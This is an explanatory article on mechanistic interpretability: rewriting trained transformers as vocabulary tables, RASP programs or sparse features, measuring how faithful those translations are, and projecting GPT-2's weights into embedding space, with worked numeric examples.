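# Model mapping: translating a trained transformer into other representations

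## What it means to translate a trained transformer

A transformer is the type of neural network behind almost all current large language models. Training sets its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A toy model has thousands of weights, and a commercial one has many billions. A person who opens the weights file sees only tables of decimals. Model mapping, or translation, rewrites all or part of a trained model in another format that people or software tools can analyse. The format may be a table over the vocabulary, a program, a state machine, or a network of sparse features, which are directions in the model's activations that often have a recognisable meaning. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the task to turning a compiled binary back into source code.

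Researchers were translating trained neural networks into other representations before the transformer existed. In the 1990s they extracted finite-state machines from recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time. A finite-state machine moves between a fixed set of states as it reads symbols. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes current work on language models as echoing this earlier research. State machines are a natural counterpart to recurrent networks, but transformers had no equally familiar one, so Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) designed a programming language to fill that role in *Thinking Like Transformers*.

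The standard for a translation is faithfulness, or how closely it reproduces the original model's outputs and, on a stricter reading, its internal computation. Faithfulness differs from accuracy on the task, because a faithful translation also reproduces the model's mistakes.

### The parts of a transformer

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The models Elhage and colleagues studied had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. "Ralph", for example, was one token after a space but two, "R" and "alph", when no space came before it. The embedding matrix W_E has one row of d numbers for each token in the vocabulary, and a token's row becomes the starting vector at its position. Older models add a second vector that encodes the position. According to *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), recent models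 typically encode position only within the attention step.

From there on, each position carries a vector that every layer reads from and adds to, the residual stream. A layer has two blocks, attention and feed-forward, and each computes a vector and adds it on:

x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + feedforward(x_mid)

Nothing else changes the stream, so at any depth it is the sum of the embedding and the output of every earlier block.

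Attention moves information between positions. It consists of several heads, each with four weight matrices: W_Q (query), W_K (key), W_V (value) and W_O (output). For analysis it helps to multiply them in pairs:

W_QK = W_Q W_Kᵀ

W_VO = W_V W_O

Many papers write W_VO as W_OV. The query-key matrix gives each pair of positions i and j a score, x_i W_QK x_jᵀ / √d_head, where d_head is the width of the head, often 64 or 128. The softmax function turns the scores at position i into positive weights a_ij that sum to 1. In a language model, a mask excludes later positions, so j never exceeds i. The head then adds the vector Σ_j a_ij x_j W_VO to the stream at position i. So W_QK determines which positions attend to which, and W_VO determines what the head copies when they do. Heads in one layer work independently, and their outputs add up. Multiplying out the matrices gives the same function in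 a form that is easier to read, but running a model this way would be "horribly inefficient", as Elhage and colleagues remark.

The feed-forward layer works on one position at a time and computes σ(x W_in) W_out, where σ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of σ(x W_in) is the activation of one neuron. The neuron's column of W_in determines which pattern activates it, and its row of W_out is the vector it adds to the stream, scaled by its activation. Many current models use a variant with an extra gating matrix, but the input and output matrices have similar roles.

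Before each block, layer normalisation replaces the vector x with γ(x − m)/s + β, where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the entries of x, and γ and β are learned. The divisor s changes with every input, so the operation is not linear and can't simply be multiplied into the matrices around it. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains that treating s as a constant makes the step linear, so its weights can be folded into the next layer. How much this changes the model needs to be measured in each case.

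The unembedding matrix W_U turns the last vector into one score, or logit, per vocabulary item, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Because the stream is a sum, the logits are also a sum if we again ignore normalisation, and each head and feed-forward layer contributes its own output times W_U. An analyst can start with these separate contributions.

### Why the weights are hard to read

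A single coordinate of the residual stream need not stand for anything. Every block reads the stream through one matrix and adds to it through another, so one could rotate all the vectors in the stream, adjust those matrices to compensate, and get a model with the same outputs but different numbers in every coordinate. The stream is therefore said to have no privileged basis. A single neuron is more likely to stand for something, since σ acts on each neuron separately and a rotation would change the result. Even so, a neuron is often polysemantic, meaning that it responds to unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that is active on city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names.

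The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features (properties of the input, such as "mentions a dog") than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in a small network trained to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept only the two most important ones, at right angles. When the features were mostly zero, it stored more of them, in directions that overlapped.

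Suppose five features are represented by directions spaced evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart. A feature at strength 1 then also registers at 0.31 along each neighbouring direction and at −0.81 along the two far ones. The ReLU removes the negative values, and a small negative bias can remove the weak positive ones. This works as long as few features are active at once. When several are, the interference adds up and the recovered values are wrong. Because the features share dimensions, a single weight usually belongs to several of them.

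Superposition in large language models is still an inference, and Barez and colleagues class it among the field's core hypotheses. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that polysemantic neurons do not prove it. If two features at right angles, each aligned with one neuron, are both rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features even though the features do not overlap.

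Sparse features are an attempt to undo the mixing. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that takes an activation vector x from the frozen model, computes a much longer list of feature activations a = σ(x W_enc + b_enc), and rebuilds the vector as x̂ = a W_dec + b_dec. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖a‖₁. The squared term penalises errors in the rebuilt vector, the other term pushes most entries of a to zero, and λ sets the balance. Each row of W_dec is the direction of one sparse feature. Zhang and colleagues give the list's typical length as 16 to 128 times the width of the model, which leaves room for each feature to have its own entry. It is harder to establish whether the model itself uses these features. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones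 on several common evaluations.

### RASP and the histogram program

RASP, the language that Weiss and colleagues designed, comes at the problem from the other end. Its name stands for Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language, and its operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. A program takes a sequence and returns another of the same length. It has three basic operations:

- **select** applies a true-or-false test to every pair of positions and returns a grid of the results, the counterpart of an attention pattern;
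- **aggregate** takes such a grid and a sequence of values, and at each position averages the values that the grid selects, the counterpart of an attention head's weighted average;
- **element-wise** operations compute something at each position separately, as a feed-forward layer does.

*Tracr* (2023) presents a compiler from RASP to transformer weights. According to the paper, the sequences that pass between RASP operations roughly correspond to the state of the residual stream. RASP has no loops that run longer on some inputs than on others, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) describes the functions that short RASP programs define as "easy to represent" for transformers.

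The histogram task is to output, for each token, how often that token occurs in the input, so "a b a" should give 2 1 2. A select that tests for equal tokens finds the right positions, but aggregate can't count them directly because it only averages, and the average of a row of ones is 1 however many there are. Weiss and colleagues force position 0 into every selection and average a marker that is 1 at position 0 and 0 elsewhere. If the selection holds w positions, the average is 1/w, and an element-wise step inverts it to get w. The last step corrects the count if position 0 would not otherwise have been selected.

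| Step | Position 0: a | Position 1: b | Position 2: a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select positions with the same token | 0, 2 | 1 | 0, 2 |
| Force position 0 into the selection | 0, 2 | 0, 1 | 0, 2 |
| Aggregate the marker (1, 0, 0) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Invert, then subtract 1 for position 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Add 1 if position 0 has the same token | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The last row needs its own select and aggregate, so the program corresponds to one layer with two heads. Weiss and colleagues tested this prediction on real networks. After ordinary training, transformers with one layer and two heads reached an average accuracy of 99.9% on the task, and those with a single head reached 91.9%.

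### The toy tasks

Besides the histogram task, this literature often uses sorting, copying and Dyck tasks. In sorting, the model outputs the input tokens in sorted order. In copying, it repeats a string, often one in which each token occurs only once. Dyck tasks concern balanced brackets. In one version, the correct output marks at each position whether the string so far is balanced (T), could still become balanced (P) or can no longer become balanced (F), so the correct output for "()())" is P T P T F.

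Researchers like these tasks because they can write down a correct algorithm in a few lines and compare a translation with it, which they can't do for a model that writes essays. But the model may have learned a different algorithm. The sorting program written by Weiss and colleagues needs two layers, one to count the smaller tokens and one to move each token to its place. Yet transformers with one layer averaged 99.0%, and their attention patterns suggested that they simply counted each token of the limited alphabet and worked out the order from the totals. Of the eight tasks in that comparison, only a histogram with a special start token produced attention patterns that clearly matched the program's. Compiled models are therefore useful for evaluating interpretability tools, which *Tracr* notes is hard to do without ground truth about how a model works. A model compiled from a program comes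 with that ground truth.

### How translations differ

Some translations are exact. Multiplying W_Q by W_Kᵀ or writing the logits as a sum doesn't change the model. But an exact translation can be as unreadable as the weights. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) studies a transformer with four layers and four heads that finds the most frequent character in a string. Once layer normalisation is treated as linear, the model has an exact equivalent in the paper's dialect of RASP, but that program is 16,201,616 lines long. Pruning reduces it to three lines, which are an approximation, and only testing can show how closely they match the model.

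Most methods start from a model already trained in the ordinary way, with no assurance that it has a readable equivalent. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) instead restricts the architecture before training so that every part of the network has a counterpart in code. The result is a Python program functionally identical to the trained network. This guarantee doesn't extend to models trained without those restrictions.

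Finally, a translation may cover the whole model or one component of it. A program can replace an entire toy transformer. A sparse autoencoder usually replaces only the activations at one place in one layer, and the original weights compute the rest. A good result for one component supports a much narrower claim than a good result for the whole model, and it may not hold for the rest of the network.

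### Measuring faithfulness

Match accuracy is the share of inputs on which the translation and the original model give the same answer. Huang and colleagues count an input as a match only if the highest-ranked token is the same at every position where the model was scored during training, and they accept a program if it matches on at least 90% of inputs. This standard is harder to meet for long outputs. A translation that agrees with the model at 99% of positions, with its disagreements scattered at random, matches only about 82% of 20-token outputs.

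A translation can have higher task accuracy than another but lower match accuracy. Suppose a model trained on the histogram task gets 900 of 1,000 test inputs right. An analyst who knows the task offers the textbook counting program as a translation. It answers all 1,000 inputs correctly, so it matches the model on only 900. Another analyst works from the weights and finds a messier program that agrees with the model on the 900 correct answers and on 80 of the 100 mistakes. It answers the other 20 inputs correctly, so it matches the model on 980 inputs but gets only 920 right.

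| | Task accuracy | Match accuracy | Mistakes reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 90% | | |
| Textbook program | 100% | 90% | 0 of 100 |
| Program from the weights | 92% | 98% | 80 of 100 |

The textbook program solves the task better, but it is a worse account of the model because it predicts none of the model's failures. It still reaches the 90% threshold. When a model is nearly always right, high match accuracy is therefore weak evidence by itself that a translation is faithful, and the inputs on which the model errs are worth checking separately.

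Match accuracy also ignores how confident the model is. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares whole probability distributions. It is Σ_t P(t) ln(P(t)/Q(t)), where P is the model's distribution over next tokens and Q is the translation's, and it is zero only when the two are identical. If the model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and the translation gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the top token is the same and the match is perfect, but the divergence is 0.31. Huang and colleagues use a pruning procedure that shortens the program while keeping the divergence low, then use match accuracy to judge whether the result is good enough.

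The natural check for a translated component of a language model is the replacement test, in which researchers put the translated component back into the model, leave everything else unchanged, and measure how much the model's behaviour changes. They often report the change as a rise in perplexity, which is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the actual next token. A model with a perplexity of 10 does about as well as if it were guessing evenly among ten tokens, so a rise from 10 to 12 is a noticeable loss.

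A small rise in perplexity doesn't guarantee that a replacement is faithful, because perplexity measures how well the altered model predicts the text rather than how closely it matches the original model. A replacement that loses some correct predictions and gains others can leave perplexity unchanged. The rise also depends on how much the component mattered. For example, if deleting a head raises perplexity by 0.1, a translation that also raises it by 0.1 has captured nothing measurable. Zhang and colleagues also warn that small reconstruction errors in sparse autoencoders may accumulate until the activations drift away from those of the original model, so replacements that work individually may fail when combined.

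All these measures are based on outputs. Two programs can sort every list identically but do it in different ways, and telling them apart requires intervening on intermediate values. Interchange intervention accuracy is a stricter measure based on this idea.

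## Attention-only models written out as word tables

Very small models can be translated into a form that is both close to exact and readable. Elhage and colleagues studied transformers with zero, one and two layers and no feed-forward blocks, and multiplied out the weights until the rows and columns of every matrix corresponded to tokens in the vocabulary. Others had already expanded attention networks into paths, so Elhage and colleagues did not claim the algebra as new. Their contribution was to use it to read trained models, and later vocabulary-based translations build on that work.

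### From word pairs to skip-trigrams

With no layers at all, a model embeds the present token and immediately unembeds it. Write t_i for the row vector that has a 1 in the place of the token at position i and 0 everywhere else. Then

logits_i = t_i W_E W_U

The product W_E W_U has one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary, and t_i picks out the current token's row. That row scores every next token, so the whole model is a table of bigrams, or pairs of adjacent tokens. Training pushes the table towards the log-probabilities of those pairs in the text. The same product appears in every larger transformer as the contribution of the path that skips all the layers. There it supplies predictions that the other parts don't make, often for specific pairs such as "Barack" followed by "Obama".

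One attention layer adds the output of every head to the embedding t_i W_E. Multiplying by W_U, with h running over the heads and j over the positions up to i, gives

logits_i = t_i W_E W_U + Σ_h Σ_j a_ij^h t_j W_E W_VO^h W_U

Elhage and colleagues call this path expansion. It turns a product with one factor per layer into a sum with one term for each path from the input to the logits. The first term is the bigram table. Every other term goes through a head, and its matrix W_E W_VO W_U also has one row and one column for each token in the vocabulary. The row for token A lists what attending to A adds to the logit of each possible next token.

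The attention weights a_ij come from scores, and these have a table too:

score_ij = t_i W_E W_QK W_Eᵀ t_jᵀ / √d_head

In this table, the row for the present token B lists how strongly B attends to each possible earlier token. Each head thus becomes two tables, which together give rules of the form "A ... B, then C", meaning that if A occurred earlier and the present token is B, the head raises the logit of C. Elhage and colleagues call these rules skip-trigrams.

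### A three-word example

This example model has a vocabulary of "salt", "pepper" and "and", with two-dimensional vectors and one attention head of dimension one. It leaves out position and layer normalisation. Its embeddings are as follows.

| Word | Embedding (row of W_E) | Unembedding (column of W_U) |
|---|---|---|
| salt | (1, 1) | (1, −1) |
| pepper | (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) |
| and | (0, −1) | (0, 2) |

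The head's value is the first number of the embedding, and the head writes that value times (−2, 0). Its key is the second number, and its query is the negative of the second number.

Each table entry is now a short sum. On the direct path from "and" to "pepper" it is 0 × (−1) + (−1) × (−1) = 1. For the value-output entry from "salt" to "pepper", the value of "salt" is 1, so the head writes (−2, 0), and multiplying this by (−1, −1) gives 2. These are the rows that matter when the present word is "and":

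| Contribution to the next word | salt | pepper | and |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct path from "and" | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Head, attending to "salt" | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| Head, attending to "pepper" | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Head, attending to "and" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the query-key table, "and" scores 1 for attending to "salt", 1 for "pepper" and −1 for itself.

On the input "salt and", the direct path gives "salt" and "pepper" equal logits. The attention scores of 1 for "salt" and −1 for "and" become weights of 0.88 and 0.12, so the head adds 0.88 times its "salt" row. The final logits are −0.76 for "salt", 2.76 for "pepper" and −2 for "and", so the model follows the rule "salt ... and, then pepper" and gives "pepper" a probability of 96%.

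### What the tables of trained models contain

Elhage and colleagues looked for the largest entries in the tables of trained one-layer models. One rule they found was "Israel ... K, then nes", which begins the word "Knesset", the name of Israel's parliament. Another was "Ralph ... R, then alph", which applies because the tokenizer splits "Ralph" when no space comes before it.

Most heads mainly copied, meaning that attending to a token raised that token's logit. To detect this without reading billions of entries, Elhage and colleagues used the eigenvalues of the value-output table. If the table maps some combination of tokens v to λv, with λ positive, then those tokens as a group raise their own logits. By this measure, 10 of 12 heads were copying. Positive eigenvalues are strong evidence of copying, but not proof, because a table can have only positive eigenvalues and still lower some token's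 logit when the head attends to that token.

The obstacle is the size of the tables. With a vocabulary of 50,000, one table has about 2.5 billion entries. A typical model in the study has 12 heads, so it needs 25 tables with more than 60 billion entries in total to represent roughly 80 million weights. Elhage and colleagues compare the result to a giant linear regression or a large database, where every number has a clear meaning but there are far too many to keep in mind.

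### The errors the tables predict

Given the current token B and an earlier token A, a head's effect on C is the attention from B to A multiplied by the value-output entry for A and C. Neither factor depends on both B and C.

Suppose a head has learned both "keep ... in, then mind" and "keep ... at, then bay". Both "in" and "at" must then attend to "keep", and the value-output row for "keep" must raise both "mind" and "bay". The head can't avoid also promoting "keep ... in, then bay" and "keep ... at, then mind". With made-up attention weights of 0.5 from "in" and 0.4 from "at", and value-output entries of 3 for "mind" and 2 for "bay", it adds:

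| Present word | to "mind" | to "bay" |
|---|---|---|
| in | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| at | 1.2 | 0.8 |

This head prefers "mind" even after "at", and no change to its attention can reverse that.

Elhage and colleagues saw such errors frequently in trained heads, but they chose their examples partly because they were interesting and did not measure how much the errors worsened the model's predictions. Other parts of the model may compensate for them. The direct path can favour "bay" after "at", and a second head can subtract what the first gets wrong. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* describes a two-head model in which one head corrects the other in this way. An error in one head's tables is therefore a prediction about that head, and finding out whether the whole model makes the same error requires checking the logits.

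### Two layers and the induction head

In a two-layer model, a head in the second layer can read what a head in the first layer wrote. If it passes that information on, the two behave like one combined head, with the product of their attention patterns and the matrix W_VO¹ W_VO². Elhage and colleagues call this a virtual head. With 12 heads in each layer, the logits are the sum of one direct path, 24 single heads and 144 virtual heads. To test whether the virtual heads mattered, the researchers recorded the attention patterns, ran the model again with the patterns fixed and the two-head paths removed, and compared the losses. In the model they examined, the virtual heads made little difference to the loss.

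First-layer heads had more influence on where second-layer heads attend, because their output also enters the second layer's queries and keys. This makes the induction head possible. Suppose the tokenizer splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley", and a text that has already mentioned the name has now reached "Durs" again.

1. When the name first appeared, a first-layer head at "ley" attended to the token just before it and added a vector recording "urs" to the stream.
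2. At the second "urs", a head in the second layer forms its query from the present token.
3. This head's keys read the vectors that the first-layer head wrote. The score is highest where the recorded token matches the present one, which is at "ley".
4. The head attends to "ley" and, having a copying value-output table, raises the logit of "ley".

The matching in step 3 is also a vocabulary table, W_E W_QK² (W_VO¹)ᵀ W_Eᵀ. Its entry for tokens A and D is the score that the current token A gives to a position just after D. Large positive values on the diagonal make the head attend to positions just after earlier occurrences of the current token. If the current token has not occurred before, the head attends to a special token at the start of the text and has no effect.

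A copying head in a one-layer model relies on learned statistics about which tokens could plausibly follow which, whereas an induction head applies one rule to any pair of tokens: if B followed A earlier in the text, predict B when A appears again. Elhage and colleagues tested induction heads on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary word statistics are useless, and the heads still attended to the right places. They later found a bug in the code behind their diagram of how heads combine, and the corrected diagram shows that two of the induction heads also depend on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

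*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tests the simple account more strictly, on another two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. The method feeds values from an unrelated text into every path that the account treats as irrelevant. If the account is right, the loss should hardly change. On tokens where induction tends to help, replacing the induction heads' entire output raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213. Keeping only the paths in the four steps above recovered 35% of that difference, so the model does use the mechanism they describe, but they leave out most of what these heads contribute. The weakest part was the query. Restricting it to the current token, with everything else intact, recovered only 51%. A version of the account that also allowed for matches over several tokens and for first-layer heads that attend to copies of the current token recovered 91%,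 and a more specific version recovered 86%.

### What the running model still has to do

The tables supply scores, but softmax can turn them into attention weights only for a given input, because the tokens in that input compete for attention. On the input "salt salt and", each "salt" in the example above gets a weight of 0.47, so the head adds 1.87 to "pepper", barely more than the 1.76 it added for a single "salt". A list of rules with fixed strengths would have added 3.52. So the two tables with the softmax reproduce the head, but a list of skip-trigrams alone does not. This competition also occurs in larger models. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) reports that in the first layer of GPT-2 small, over a third of the features described by skip-gram rules have at least one "distractor" competing for attention.

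An analyst can avoid the softmax by running the model once, recording the attention weights and holding them fixed. The logits are then a linear function of the tokens. This explains the output given where the model attended, but not why it attended there. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues call that question the core remaining problem in understanding attention.

Position adds more terms. The models that Elhage and colleagues studied add position vectors only when computing queries and keys, so the value-output tables stay the same, but the query-key scores depend on the tokens' positions. A few heads respond mostly to position. *Explaining the Transformer Circuits Framework by Example* works through a one-layer model that outputs the largest number in a list. The model's query-key table was unreadable until the author added the position vectors to the embeddings.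 The query-key table then showed that larger numbers get more attention, and the value-output table showed that the head copies whatever it attends to.

Layer normalisation complicates the tables of a one-layer model only slightly. The first normalisation acts on the embeddings alone, so an analyst can apply it to every row of W_E in advance. The last one divides all the contributions at a position by the same number, which leaves their relative sizes unchanged. In deeper models, different paths go through different normalisations, which makes them harder to compare. One remedy is to remove the normalisation, as *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) does for every GPT-2 model. This makes each component's direct contribution to the logits exact and raises GPT-2 XL's loss by 0.03.

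### Where the exact account ends

Feed-forward layers are a more serious obstacle. Path expansion still works up to a neuron's input, giving tables of how each token excites or inhibits the neuron, directly or through a head. In a one-layer model it also works from the neuron's output to the logits. But the function between input and output is nonlinear, so the neuron's output is not generally the sum of what each path would produce alone. If one path contributes 2 to a neuron and another contributes −1, ReLU returns 1, but applying ReLU to each path separately and adding the results gives 2. There is no general way to divide the output among the paths. Feed-forward layers also hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

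Bilinear layers, which multiply two linear functions of the input together entry by entry, would avoid the problem. Each function is a sum over paths, so their product is a sum over pairs of paths. Sharkey (2023) writes out the full expansion for one layer in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*. In models of about 120 million parameters, bilinear layers performed at least as well as standard ones. SwiGLU layers performed slightly better, but the expansion fails for them because they apply a nonlinear function to one of the two factors.

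Deep models are hard to write out this way even without feed-forward layers, because the number of terms grows exponentially with depth. With L layers of H heads each, the logits are a sum of (1 + H)^L terms. Two layers of 12 heads give 169 terms, and 12 such layers give about 23 trillion, not counting the terms added by expanding the queries and keys.

Later researchers extended the tables to all of GPT-2's weights, although the extended tables are only approximate. They kept the split of each head into a query-key part and a value-output part. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Chris Olah rewrites both tables with sparse features in place of tokens. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) finds the induction head in a two-layer model that also has feed-forward layers. It replaces the signal on one connection at a time with its average and measures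 how much the predictions change.

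## GPT-2's weights projected into embedding space

In an attention-only model with one or two layers, word tables follow from the algebra, because every path starts at a token's embedding and ends at the logits. A head in the fifteenth layer of GPT-2 reads a vector that fourteen layers have already changed, so a word table for it needs a further assumption. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) assumes that such vectors can still be interpreted when projected onto the vocabulary, and on that basis projects the weights of all GPT-2's heads and feed-forward layers. Geva and others had already projected the output vectors of feed-forward neurons in this way.

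The method uses only the model's weights, without any input text. Most of the work is on GPT-2 medium, which has 345 million parameters and 24 layers with 16 attention heads each. GPT-2 suits the method because it uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to produce logits. BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words, has a small nonlinear network before its logits, so the derivation does not strictly apply to it.

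### The identity and its four uses

Let d be the width of the model, e the vocabulary size and E the d × e matrix with one column per vocabulary item. E is W_U in the notation used so far, and in GPT-2 it is also the transpose of W_E. Multiplying a stream vector x by E gives x̂ = xE, which has one score for each vocabulary item. At the last layer, these scores are the logits if we ignore normalisation.

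Since e is larger than d, E normally has a right inverse, a matrix E' for which EE' = I. For any matrix A with d columns,

A = A(EE') = (AE)E'

so E' recovers A from its projection AE, and the projection loses nothing. Dar and colleagues insert EE' wherever the model multiplies a stream vector by a weight.

A feed-forward neuron has an input vector k, which they call its key, and an output vector v, its value. The neuron's activation depends on the product of x and k:

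x kᵀ = (xE)(E'kᵀ) = x̂ (kE'ᵀ)ᵀ

The vector kE'ᵀ is therefore the key in vocabulary coordinates. The model adds the value to the stream, so its projection is simply vE. For a head, the same insertion gives

x_i W_QK x_jᵀ = x̂_i (E' W_QK E'ᵀ) x̂_jᵀ

(x_j W_VO) E = x̂_j (E' W_VO E)

Both bracketed matrices are e × e tables over pairs of vocabulary items.

| Weights | Exact projection | Projection used in practice |
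|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward value v | vE | vE |
| Feed-forward key k | kE'ᵀ | kE |
| Query-key matrix | E' W_QK E'ᵀ | Eᵀ W_QK E |
| Value-output matrix | E' W_VO E | Eᵀ W_VO E |

The last column replaces E' with the transpose of E. In GPT-2, the two attention formulas then become W_E W_QK W_Eᵀ and W_E W_VO W_U, the same tables as in the attention-only models. The new claim is that these formulas remain informative deep inside a full transformer.

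The derivation leaves out biases and layer normalisation. Dar and colleagues argue that normalisation changes only a vector's length. Dividing by s does only that, but subtracting the mean and rescaling by γ also change the vector's direction. An analyst could fold the subtraction and rescaling into the matrices.

### An example with three words and two dimensions

Suppose the vocabulary is "river", "bank" and "money", with embeddings (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1). One right inverse of E, the pseudo-inverse, has rows (2/3, −1/3), (1/3, 1/3) and (−1/3, 2/3). Take a stream vector x = (2, 1) and a neuron with key k = (1, 0) and value v = (0, 1).

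| | river | bank | money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stream vector, xE | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Value, vE | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Key, exact | 2/3 | 1/3 | −1/3 |
| Key, with the transpose | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the original two dimensions, the product of x and k is 2. The exact key also gives 2 × 2/3 + 3 × 1/3 − 1 × 1/3 = 2. With ReLU, the neuron adds 2v to the stream, which raises "bank" and "money" by 2 each. The transposed key instead gives 2 × 1 + 3 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 5. Rescaling would not fix this, because for a stream vector of (1, 2) the true product is 1 and the transpose gives 4.

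A head of width one works in the same way. Let its value-output matrix be kᵀv, so that it reads the first coordinate and writes to the second. Its tables are:

| Attending to | Exact: river, bank, money | Transpose: river, bank, money |
|---|---|---|
| river | 0, 2/3, 2/3 | 0, 1, 1 |
| bank | 0, 1/3, 1/3 | 0, 1, 1 |
| money | 0, −1/3, −1/3 | 0, 0, 0 |

The exact table maps the projected vector (2, 3, 1) to (0, 2, 2), which is what the head adds to the logits, while the transposed table maps it to (0, 5, 5). If the query-key matrix is also kᵀv, the true attention score from x to a position holding (1, 2) is 4, but the transposed table gives 25. After a softmax, an error this large could completely change where the head attends.

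A wider head is a sum of products of one column and one row, with 64 such products in each GPT-2 medium head. Dar and colleagues call these products subheads and also project their column and row vectors separately.

### Why they use the transpose

Nobody can read 50,000 scores for every vector, so analysts look only at the highest ones. But the pseudo-inverse is exact only if they keep every entry. In the example, the largest entry of the stream vector is for "bank" and the largest entry of the exact key is for "river". If an analyst keeps only the largest entry of each, the product of the two vectors is 0 instead of 2.

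Dar and colleagues measured this loss on 300 random vectors. They projected pairs of vectors, one with E and the other with the candidate inverse, kept only the 1,000 largest entries, and compared the resulting products with the true ones. The similarity was 0.83 with the transpose and 0.10 with the pseudo-inverse. For short lists in GPT-2 medium, the transpose also did better on actual feed-forward values, and the two were about equal on hidden states (vectors taken from the stream as the model runs). With very long lists, the order reversed. In GPT-2 large, the pseudo-inverse gave erratic results but was better for most list lengths.

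The transposed key kE also has a direct meaning, since its entries are the neuron's responses to each word's embedding. In the example, the neuron responds equally to "river" and "bank" and not at all to "money". If x is a weighted sum of embeddings, multiplying kE by the sum's coefficients gives the exact product of k and x. For example, the vector (2, 1) is "river" plus "bank", so the product is 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2. The coefficients are not unique when there are more words than dimensions, and they differ from the projected scores in x̂. The transposed tables therefore describe how the model's weights act on word embeddings, but multiplying them with projected stream vectors doesn't reproduce the model's numbers.

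### What the projected weights contain

Dar and colleagues listed the 50 largest entries in the value-output tables of some of GPT-2 medium's 384 heads. Head 7 in layer 21 pairs parts of names with whole names, such as "Ram" with "Ramos" and "Hug" with "Hughes". Head 9 in layer 20 pairs prepositions with nouns that often follow them, such as "on" with "behalf" and "under" with "regime". Head 13 in layer 19 pairs the first letter of a word with its last token, such as "G" with "vernment". Other heads concern gender, geography or parts of speech. The researchers chose these heads by hand, so the lists show that readable heads exist but not how common they are.

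They also selected the feed-forward examples, sampling from neurons whose key and value shared at least 15% of their 100 highest-scoring items. Only about 5% of neurons met this condition. In these neurons, the key and value often concern the same topic, such as months or organs of the body. In a separate comparison without that filter, a key resembled its own value more than it resembled a random value from the same layer.

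The projection can also be used to search for neurons. For example, ranking all values by their product with the average embedding of "cm", "kg" and "inches" finds neurons related to measurement.

One experiment did run the model. Dar and colleagues fed GPT-2 medium 60 film reviews from the IMDB dataset and recorded the hidden state at every token and layer. For each hidden state they took the most active weight vectors in the layer that produced it and computed

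R = |top(ĥ) ∩ (top(ŵ_1) ∪ ... ∪ top(ŵ_m))| / 100

where ĥ is the projected hidden state, ŵ_1 to ŵ_m are the projected weight vectors and top(·) is the set of 100 highest-scoring items. R is the share of the hidden state's top items that also appear near the top of some active weight vector. It was higher than when they substituted a random hidden state, for feed-forward keys and values and for the value and output vectors of heads. Dar and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of projection mirror each other "at least to some extent".

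Some of that overlap was inevitable because the model has just added the active feed-forward values to the hidden state. Their top items should appear there whether or not they mean anything. The result for keys is more informative, since the model never adds keys to the hidden state.

Changes in weights gave clearer lists. The researchers fine-tuned the top three layers of the 12-layer GPT-2 base to classify IMDB reviews as positive or negative, subtracted the old weights from the new and projected the difference. The top items often expressed an opinion of a film, such as "amazing", "masterpiece" and "incompetence". This held for the query, key and value matrices of the heads and for feed-forward keys, but not for feed-forward values or the heads' output matrices, possibly because the classifier had replaced the usual output layer, so training no longer favored vectors that E turns into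 words. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) uses the idea of reading fine-tuning changes through the vocabulary to detect hidden backdoors.

### Comparing and joining models through their vocabulary

Two models trained from different random seeds don't share a coordinate system, but if they share a tokenizer, their weights can be projected onto the same vocabulary. Dar and colleagues tested this with MultiBERTs, a set of 25 copies of BERT-base trained from different seeds. For two copies, A and B, they projected all the weight vectors of one kind using each model's own embedding matrix, then correlated every projected vector in A with every one in B. They averaged the absolute correlations for each pair of layers and used a standard assignment algorithm to match each layer of A with exactly one layer of B, maximizing the sum of these averages.

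For every kind of weight, layers mostly matched the layer at the same depth in the other model. Without the projection, the matches looked random. This is good evidence that the vocabulary provides common coordinates. The matching held in BERT even though the theory does not strictly apply there. It is weaker evidence that individual vectors are readable, because an average over thousands of pairs can reveal a correlation too faint to notice in any one pair.

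In a harder test, the researchers joined two models without any training. They passed hidden states from GPT-2 medium through the vocabulary and into the three fine-tuned layers of the GPT-2 base sentiment classifier. The conversion is a single matrix,

K = E_A E_B⁺

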